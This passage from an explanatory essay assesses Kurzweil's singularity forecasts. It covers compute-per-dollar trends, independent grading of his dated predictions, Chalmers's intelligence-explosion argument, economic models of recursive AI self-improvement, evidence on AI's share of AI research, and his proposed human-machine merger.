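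They found the reverse. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes 18 times as much research effort. Research productivity, the contribution of each unit of effort to the growth rate, has therefore fallen to about an eighteenth of what it was. The economists found similar declines in research on crop yields and medicine, and they estimate that research productivity across the American economy halves every 13 years.

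This is compatible with exponential growth in computing, which the industry delivered for decades, but it fits badly with Kurzweil's explanation. By his equation for growing resources, 18 times the effort should have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks, but it hardly changed. The growing difficulty of the remaining problems cancelled the gains from better tools, and companies kept up the two-year doubling by hiring more people. They cannot go on multiplying their research staff by 18 every few decades forever, unless AI systems can do the research.

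### What a dollar buys

Kurzweil's most testable claim concerns how much computing a dollar buys. In 2010 he still described its history over 110 years as "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential growth".

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by an average of about 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At that rate it doubles every 21 months, with a range of 16 to 27 months. Kurzweil's 2005 curve has a doubling time of about 11 months for 2020. The 16-month doubling time in his 2024 book is only just within Epoch AI's range, at the fast end.

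Small differences in doubling time compound into large gaps. Nvidia's GB300 chip, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, so it offers 37 times as much performance for the price. This gain is already well past the fourteenfold limit Modis proposed. Kurzweil's curve, by contrast, rises by a factor of about 770 over the same nine years.

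Computing power per dollar is also below the curve. The best value in Epoch AI's data is from Google's 2024 TPU v6e chip, which provides 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. If an eight-bit calculation counts as eight bit-operations, $1,000 buys about 4.5 × 10^14 calculations per second. The curve gives 2.3 × 10^16 for 2024, about fifty times more, and reaches the chip's level around 2019.

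The lag of five or six years matters to a forecast for 2045 mainly because it is growing. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, $1,000 will not buy the 10^26 calculations per second that Kurzweil's calculation requires until about 2090, while his curve reaches that figure in 2049. Even at 66 per cent a year, the upper end of the interval, the date would be about 2076.

These comparisons favour Kurzweil in one respect, because they use the prices of chips alone, while he plotted the prices of complete machines. Epoch AI has a separate series for Nvidia's data-centre hardware that includes the server and the connections between chips. Neither series covers the cost of running the machines. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that the purchase prices in its own chart omit electricity and cooling.

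Hardware prices also leave out improvements in software, where the evidence is better for Kurzweil. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given score with an AI model on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of five to ten every year, much faster than his hardware curve. Competition between sellers, better chips and better algorithms all contributed to the fall. But the measurements cover only a few years, too few to establish a law that is supposed to hold for a century or more. *The Price of Progress* also finds that much recent progress on advanced tests required models that cost more to run, so the best available performance has not become cheaper nearly as fast.

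### From cheap computing to faster technology

Even if Kurzweil's price curve had been exactly right, it would measure only the price of computation, and faster computers speed up other technologies only to the extent that computation limits them. A drug might take ten years to develop, with one year spent on computation and nine on laboratory work and trials with patients. If computers became a thousand times faster, development would still take slightly more than nine years. Making them another thousand times faster would save less than nine hours.

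Kurzweil partly accepts this. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he restricts the law to information technologies and says it does not apply to razors, which have gone from one blade to several. But he expects the restriction to matter less as other fields become information technologies. He argues that medicine already has, because the cost of reading a letter of DNA has halved every year and researchers can now design treatments on computers. But patients' bodies respond to treatment no faster than before, and cheaper sequencing does not by itself show doctors how to act on the results.

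The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related complaint in *The Singularity Is Far*. Kurzweil sees exponential curves everywhere, from transistors to economic output and the resolution of brain scans. But the number of DNA letters read can grow exponentially while progress in curing disease remains slow. Even for AI, price-performance is an indirect measure of progress. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, treats the singularity as a claim about the growth rate of machine intelligence, which need not match that of hardware. If every tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points to a test score, exponential growth in hardware yields only linear progress on the test.

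### Grading the predictions

Kurzweil has also made hundreds of dated predictions about particular products and habits. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the world of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009, judging 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 per cent, a figure his admirers often repeat. The engineer Dan Luu, who has reviewed the records of several futurists, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis calling it "a stunning 86% accuracy rate".

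Kurzweil uses "essentially correct" for a prediction that will probably come true within a year or two. He defends the category with a plot from his own film, in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. In that case he would lose his bet on the date, but he thinks his vision of the future would have been right and the sceptics' wrong. This is a fair point about his vision, but it is less helpful for judging whether he can predict dates accurately, which a forecast for 2045 requires.

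Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, looked for judges with less stake in the result. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on the forum LessWrong and on Reddit. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false, which produced 531 ratings. Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, but told the volunteers not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt and to interpret them as a reader in 1999 would have. A second group, on Youtopia, a website where people earned points for good works, rated almost the same list under similar instructions.

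Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom rated every statement. The percentages for that year appear in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| Year predicted | Who graded | Statements | True or nearly so | Partly true or undecided | False or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
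| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The volunteers' percentages are shares of all their ratings, and the last row adds up to more than 100 because of rounding. More than half of the ratings for 2019 were "false", the lowest grade. Five of the statements, most of them about convincing virtual reality, were rejected by every volunteer who rated them.

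The volunteers were not a random sample, and some may not have known which gadgets were already on sale. The two groups' scores for 2009 also differed by twelve points, so the result depends heavily on who is judging. But neither group's score came near the 86 per cent Kurzweil gave himself. Armstrong concludes that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. It is hard to check whether he is an acceptable forecaster. Armstrong thinks that even 30 per cent is far better than chance, but he has no base rate and calls this a subjective impression.

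Most of the disagreement comes from loose wording. Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He reaches a dozen by imagining someone at a desk, including the printer along with the phone and music player, and counting each core of a multi-core processor as a separate computer. He grades the prediction "essentially correct", but it was false if a computer is a device that people wear or carry.

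He also predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. He grades this as correct, citing iPods clipped to sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. But a reader in 1999 is unlikely to have considered a computer in a pocket to be embedded in the jacket.

How a grader divides a passage can also change the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, so the sentence scores 50 per cent if counted as two predictions but fails if counted as one. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* finds a similar loophole in the forecast that computers would disappear by 2010. The forecast was literally wrong, but it can be read loosely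 to mean only that digital devices would become smaller, smarter and more popular.

A commenter on Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil tends to overestimate changes in hardware and biology and does much better with software. Several of his software predictions for 2019, such as live captions and machine translation in ordinary conversation, came true at about the right time, although the trends of 1999 gave little reason to expect them. Human-level AI is mainly a software prediction, but the merger depends on nanobots and brain interfaces, which fall under hardware and biology, where he has been too optimistic.

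### The 2029 date

Kurzweil's best-known dated forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 he and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet $20,000 on it, with the winnings going to a foundation of the winner's choice. Under their rules, three judges each spend two hours in text conversation with the computer and two hours with each of three humans, and the computer must, among other things, convince at least two of the judges that it is human.

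Language models have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave judges five minutes to chat with a human and a machine at the same time. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to act as a particular kind of person. A two-hour test with a suspicious judge is much harder, because the judge can ask for sustained reasoning and come back to earlier answers.

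Other forecasters use different targets. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed 23 August 2028 as the predicted date for "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and learn to play an old video game. The predicted date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. That system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and sound as well as text, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a model car from instructions.

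*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates. Its median expert expects AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster (a forecaster with an outstanding record) in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A machine could win Kurzweil's bet and still fall far short of that standard, so the 2029 and 2050 forecasts are compatible.

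Recent progress makes 2029 look much more reasonable than it did when Kurzweil chose it. METR, which tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). By spring 2026 the best model had reached at least 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its tasks unreliable. METR also found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with more than six months over the whole period since 2019. Kurzweil expected this kind of acceleration, but METR measured it over a short period and on software tasks that suit the models.

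It gives less support to the law from which he derived his dates. Epoch AI puts the yearly growth of computing capacity at 2.6 times. Better value per dollar would provide growth of only 1.5 times, so most of the growth must come from buying more chips. In the same year, according to Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times, and improvements beyond raw computing power account for the difference. Kurzweil allowed for rising investment and better software, but he did not predict how fast either would grow. Investment on this scale also cannot keep rising faster than the economy for long. On the present trend, $1,000 in 2029 will buy less than half of one per cent of the computing power on his curve, even if a computer wins his bet that year.

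## Would AI that improves AI set off an intelligence explosion?

Kurzweil's hardware curve would matter much less if AI systems took over the research that improves AI. Progress would then depend mainly on how much each generation could improve the next, and Good's intelligence explosion might begin on chips that already exist. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed humans at everything, including the design of machines. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to identify the premises this conclusion needs.

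### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His argument has three premises:

- AI will exist before long (the equivalence premise).
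- Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after (the extension premise).
- Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after (the amplification premise).

Together the premises imply that there will be superintelligence. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, so he is far more cautious than Kurzweil. Every premise carries the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research, keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument does not require the machines to be conscious.

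Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who study the risks of AI, objected that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, because nobody would exist to notice the places where it failed to produce intelligence. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers gives this objection enough weight that he relies mainly on the emulation argument.

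The extension premise depends on an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since getting better at reproducing doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a perfect emulation is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. If they reach human-level AI this way, as now seems likely, the extension premise seems fairly safe to assume.

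The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that nobody can extend a method without limit. Chalmers replied that his argument needs only a small, finite extension to get from AI to AI+, after which more intelligent systems would invent new methods. The amplification premise, which covers the steps after AI+, depends on what he calls the *proportionality thesis* rather than on extendibility. The thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

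Whether AI that improves AI would set off an intelligence explosion depends largely on whether each gain in intelligence allows a proportionate further gain. If each generation designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. But if each gain is only half the previous one (10 per cent, then 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on), intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

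Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is thin evidence because it compares two people at one moment in history, when the idea of a computer was still there to be found, whereas the thesis concerns many generations of designers who gradually use up the good ideas. Chalmers calls the thesis the key issue and was disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it.

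He also repeats a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences. In it, a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do, could train even better teachers, leading to a teaching explosion. Nobody expects one, probably because the pupils' brains set a limit. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so if Good's argument is better, it must be because of some fact about designing machines.

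Faster hardware could partly compensate if gains in intelligence bring smaller gains in the ability to design smarter AI. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of research, and the researchers are AI systems that run on those computers. The next doubling takes two years, the one after takes one year, then six months, and the series ends after four years. Physical limits would stop the doublings before then, and building a chip factory would still take years. But even a modest gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, might produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

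One ability might also grow explosively without the others. Chalmers restates the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. His version requires an ability, such as programming, that AI can use to build systems with more of that same ability. Gains in that ability must also bring gains in the ones people care about, such as science or making peace. He expects enough of these links to make an explosion interesting but regards their strength as an open question.

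The obstacle he considers most likely is that people, or the machines themselves, will choose not to build successors. This no longer looks far-fetched. The head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has called for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, as Klainerman (2026), a mathematician, recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

### Walsh, Yampolskiy and Thorstad

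The AI researcher Toby Walsh expected machines to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow. His paper *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives six arguments against one. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answered each argument in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He agrees that most of the obstacles Walsh describes are real, and had listed nearly all of them himself two years earlier, but he thinks an explosion is more likely than Walsh does.

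Walsh argues that speed alone does not make anything intelligent, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has given a dog thousands of years of training. His better example is an old Intel processor, which is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster. This shows that some abilities depend on speed, but not that inventing better algorithms is one of them.

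Walsh also sees no reason why growth should take off just as machines pass humans. He is probably right, but Chalmers's argument doesn't require it to take off at that point. A system far below human level overall could start the process if it were good enough at improving itself.

In what he considers one of his strongest arguments, Walsh distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving one's own ability. He quotes Chalmers's claim that people who had produced AI by machine learning would probably soon improve the learning algorithm, and asks why that should be so. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but speech recognition had not helped to improve deep learning, which people had improved with difficulty. People also find it easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning in general.

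Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence would by definition be better than humans at AI research too, but he calls this objection probably the strongest. It has since lost some force, because a system that writes and tests code can do some deep learning research, unlike a speech recogniser. Klainerman, himself a sceptic, cites AlphaEvolve, which proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some that its developers use to train its underlying language model.

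Such gains may not continue indefinitely. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) describes running a program that speeds up other programs on its own source code. It might become 20 per cent more efficient the first time and 3 per cent the second, and after a few more rounds the gains would stop. He therefore reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also become better at improving themselves, and in 2015 he knew of none.

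Walsh illustrates diminishing returns with a machine whose every improvement is half the size of the last, so it might never do more than double its intelligence. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. The mathematics is correct, but this series needs 12,367 terms to reach ten. A machine that improved this way would eventually become superintelligent, but there would be no explosion unless the generations also became much shorter.

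Walsh's remaining arguments concern the limits set by physics and the theory of computation. For example, no increase in intelligence will let a computer solve an undecidable problem. Yampolskiy accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think they lie close to the human level, and Walsh admits he has none either.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks that the intelligence explosion is an extraordinary hypothesis and that its defenders, including Chalmers, have not supported the growth rates they assume. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the parts of a process nobody can speed up limit the rest, and that large increases in computing power often bring much smaller gains in performance. Chalmers published his replies years earlier, so they do not address Thorstad directly. Turing's example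 is not enough to answer Thorstad, whose objection is about growth that has to continue over many steps.

### A growth model

Economists have since restated the proportionality thesis in terms of a quantity they can try to estimate, r, which is the number of times AI capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative AI research effort. In the simplest model, AI systems do all the research, and a system with twice the capability does research twice as fast.

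Each doubling of capability then requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). It therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the previous doubling did, but the effort arrives at twice the rate. The length of each doubling, compared with the one before, is

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
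|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

With r = 2, growth is hyperbolic, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.4 years. With r = 1, growth is exponential, and with r = 0.5, capability rises by the same amount every year. Kurzweil considered the equation dW/dt = W^a for the growth of knowledge, and a in that equation equals 2 − 1/r. No real process would keep the same r forever, and an explosion would end when the remaining improvements became hard enough to push r below 1.

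Fast progress alone therefore does not show that an explosion has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strong the feedback is with how quickly research gets harder. In its simplest model, more productive researchers can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. A system may also cross the threshold for self-amplification before anyone notices an acceleration.

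The most detailed attempt to apply such a model comes from nine economists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drop the assumption that AI does all the research. They ask when there would be a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI capabilities grow faster and faster without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Their condition is that the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

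- the return to research, which corresponds to r;
- the percentage increase in research effort from a 1 per cent increase in AI capability;
- the percentage increase in AI capability from a 1 per cent increase in algorithmic efficiency.

By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples every year, so training a model to a given level takes a third as much computing power as it did the year before. Research staff and computing power for experiments have also grown roughly threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, the boundary between explosion and slowdown in the simple model.

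The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests on one scale. Raising the index by one point takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency, so the acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of their own speed that the gain per point has been around 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. They conclude that no self-sustaining acceleration is under way, though the figure appears to be rising.

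This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates, and the table shows what each would imply if research effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Productivity gain per index point needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5× | 0.37 | 42% |
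| Initial training, largest models | 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| Initial training | 3× | 1.00 | 15% |
| All stages of training | 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% |
| All stages of training | 10× | 2.10 | 7% |

By the highest estimate, the current 9 per cent would already be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

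### Can researchers do without more computing power?

The simple model treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI research requires both people or programs to devise experiments and computers to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took the rest.

The dispute is about the extent to which additional researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Suppose AI gives a laboratory a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips. If labour and computing contribute equally and can partly replace each other, research effort might rise about 32-fold, the square root of a thousand. An r of 2 would then have the effect of an r of 1, and the explosion would become ordinary exponential growth. But if every useful idea requires an experiment of a fixed size, the extra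 researchers will soon have to wait for computers to become available.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. One attempt to find out, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff or twice the computers.

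Better researchers might also waste fewer experiments. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026), who works at the drug company Pfizer, estimates how much this could help. In his model, a researcher recognises a productive hypothesis with some probability and otherwise picks one at random. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a researcher with perfect judgement succeeds about five times as often as one who recognises a productive hypothesis 10 per cent of the time. This advantage never exceeds tenfold, however rare productive hypotheses are.

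That ceiling follows from Luuk's assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of hypothesis and that each test takes equally long for everyone, but a clever researcher may find a quicker test. His finding that slow experiments limit progress is more robust. When each simulated test took a hundred times as long, even a researcher with perfect judgement needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. He accepts that the constraint is weaker for purely digital work, which includes much of AI research, though large training experiments can still require a lot of time and many chips.

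A company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips, which could relieve the shortage. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model but expect it to be slower than the software-only loop. Growth through this loop would also resemble Good's explosion less, because it would depend on building factories and power stations.

AI may also be good at only part of the research. Suppose two stages of a training process use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. The whole process still needs just over half as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI-assisted research is likely to advance in "growth spurts" that end when the neglected parts become the bottleneck. They also warn that AI could become very good at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at other economically valuable work, a modern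 version of Chalmers's worry about the links between abilities.

### What AI contributes to AI research so far

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer now adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. When Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

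Even if the estimate of a fourfold gain is accurate, it would not show that an explosion had begun. A single jump in productivity speeds up research for a time, but the remaining problems still get harder. The acceleration can sustain itself only if each further improvement in the models brings another large enough jump. The work that people still do also limits the speedup. If they do 5 per cent of it and AI does the rest instantly, research becomes at most twenty times faster. Anthropic expects human code review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

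Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

Models did much worse on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, the contest's 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000 on improving it, but they made only small contributions.

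The different starting points probably explain much of the contrast. Anthropic's code still had room for gains that a person could find within a day, while the contestants had already found most of the easy ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent optimising an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples. A robot that reaches only the lower branches greatly speeds up the first part of the harvest but hardly speeds up the rest.

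Claude has also worked on a less tightly defined problem, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Humans chose the problem and decided how to score the results. The solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. This is a serious limitation because recursive self-improvement depends on discoveries that work on the next generation of models.

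Choosing what to work on remains harder for the models. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked various models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's in 51 per cent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the human had chosen badly, the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The increase does suggest that the models are improving, if Claude can be trusted to grade suggestions from other Claude models.

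The same doubt applies to Anthropic's figures for coding. Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded. Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement in choosing goals, and acknowledges that no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

Klainerman thinks present AI systems are nowhere near sustaining their own improvement. He compares them with attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists can make many of a cell's components but cannot get them to sustain one another. AI systems improve particular parts of their machinery, towards goals that people have set. He asks what goal of this kind could have led a machine to discover calculus or the theory of evolution.

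Anthropic has answered a similar objection by arguing that breakthroughs of that kind come years apart even in AI, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research considerably without inventing a new paradigm. But incremental work on an existing method is also where diminishing returns are most likely, so Klainerman's objection is stronger against an explosion that continues for many generations than against a few years of rapid progress.

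### Kurzweil's gradual rise

Kurzweil expects machines to help design their successors, but he does not expect one machine to far surpass everyone else within weeks. He predicts that AI will reach the human level in 2029 and that the singularity will come in 2045. Between those dates, he expects people to connect their brains to computers, so the minds improving the technology will become partly biological and partly artificial.

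Chalmers's argument allows for enhanced humans to take part in an intelligence explosion. Under his definitions, a person with computer implants counts as an artificial system, so a sufficiently enhanced human would be AI+ and might discover further enhancements that nobody could find today. But he suspects that improving a brain with a biological core would be "at best a first stage" of an explosion, because neurons are slow and the brain's architecture may also impose limits.

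The feedback could also run through many organisations rather than a single machine. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* describes how shared discoveries can make research as a whole self-amplifying, even when no single organisation could sustain the process alone. This is closer to Kurzweil's idea of a civilisation that keeps improving its tools than to Good's ultraintelligent machine.

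Kurzweil's timetable nevertheless requires growth to stay within a fairly narrow range. Suppose AI systems do all the research from 2029 and their first doubling in capability takes a year. With r = 2, the explosion would reach its physical limits by the middle of 2032, when people on his timeline would barely have begun to connect their brains to computers. With r = 0.5, the first four doublings alone would take fifteen years, and any faster progress would have to come from more chips and money. Steady exponential growth until 2045 requires r to stay close to 1, or enough new investment to make up for a lower r.

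## Why and how does Kurzweil want humans to merge with machines?

Kurzweil wants humans to merge with machines so that they can share in the growth of machine intelligence. He thinks the coming change is too radical for us to comprehend with our current minds, but he promises in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". He also believes that extending our minds is humanity's purpose, so he would probably recommend merging even if nobody risked being left behind.

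### The argument in premises

Kurzweil has never set out his case step by step, but what he has written and said since 2001 amounts to the following argument:

1. Machines will become more intelligent than any unaided human. (Technical)
2. Nobody can speed up or enlarge biological thought enough to keep up with them. (Technical)
3. Engineers can join machine intelligence to a human brain so that both work as one system. (Technical)
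4. When the machine part of such a mind grows, the person's own intelligence grows with it. (Mainly philosophical)
5. Therefore, humans who merge will not be left behind.
6. Merging is better for humans than staying as they are. (A claim about value)
7. Therefore, humans should merge.

Premise 1 is Kurzweil's forecast that by 2029 AI will be "better than all humans" in every skill that any human has, according to the review in Business Standard.

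Kurzweil supports premise 2 by arguing that neurons are much slower than electronic circuits. Knowledge is also hard to transfer from one brain to another. Kurzweil complained around 2001 that he could not download his knowledge of French to anyone else. He expected a machine with human-level intelligence to complete a twenty-year education in weeks or days and then pass what it had learned on to other machines.

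Kurzweil expects medicine and genetic engineering to improve our bodies, but in the Q&A about his 2005 book he says that "perfecting our biology will only get us so far". Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose machine intelligence doubles every year and geneticists find a way to make people ten times more intelligent. Machines would make up that gain in three years and four months. If machine intelligence doubled only every 21 months, the rate Epoch AI measured for the performance per dollar of AI chips, they would need just under six years. Unless machines stop improving, a single improvement to human intelligence, however large, only delays the date when people fall behind.

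Premise 3 requires a very close connection between the brain and a computer. Kurzweil wants artificial intelligence at billions of places in the brain, rather than "one thin pipe" between the two, so that a person would have a million times as many connections as a biological brain.

Premise 4 is easy to miss because it seems to follow from premise 3. A woman whose brilliant assistant whispered answers to her through an implant in her ear would win every quiz, and she would do even better if the assistant became twice as clever. But most people would say that the assistant had become more intelligent and that she had only become better informed. Premise 4 is true only if the machine is part of the person's thinking, and an engineer cannot establish that just by measuring how much data passes through the implant. Kurzweil's best reason for believing premise 4 comes from his theory of the neocortex.

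### From the phone to the cloud

Kurzweil thinks the merger has begun in a small way with phones and search engines, which already serve as memory outside the head. Some people say they would never connect their brains to a computer. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he replies that twenty years ago they would not have expected to carry a phone everywhere either. He is right that attitudes can change quickly, but people who regret buying a phone can leave it at home, and a device inside the brain might be much harder to get rid of.

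Kurzweil expects simulations of particular people by the end of this decade, built from the messages, photographs, videos and conversations they have left online. He calls such a replica "You 2", according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. A replica with someone's memories and personality might comfort a grieving family, but it would not by itself be a merger in the sense of premise 3, because it runs separately and the person it copies thinks no faster than before. It would help that person keep up with machines only if the replica *were* that person, which is a separate question about identity.

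In most of his accounts, Kurzweil expects human brains to be connected to computers in the 2030s. Brain-computer interfaces would first bring artificial components into people's decisions, and nanobots would then do most of the connecting. In Worth's *Humanity Enhanced*, Kurzweil predicts these nanobots for 2030, while Press and Appearances' *The hierarchy in your brain* (2014) reports a prediction that they would enter the brain in twenty years, or about 2034. The nanobots, which do not exist yet, would reach the brain through the capillaries, without surgery, and link neurons wirelessly to computers in the cloud.

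The same nanobots could provide virtual reality from inside the nervous system. They would block the signals from a person's eyes, ears and skin and replace them with those that a virtual place would produce. When the person wanted to return to the real world, the nanobots would do nothing. Kurzweil also expects the nanobots to let people communicate directly from brain to brain and experience someone else's sensations and emotional reactions.

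Once people connect their brains to machines, the machine part of the mind would quickly outgrow the biological part. In the 2005 Q&A, Kurzweil says that the biological part is "essentially fixed in capacity" while the machine part doubles every year. If the two had equal capacity in 2032, the machine part would be about 8,000 times larger by 2045, and the brain would supply roughly 0.01 per cent of the total.

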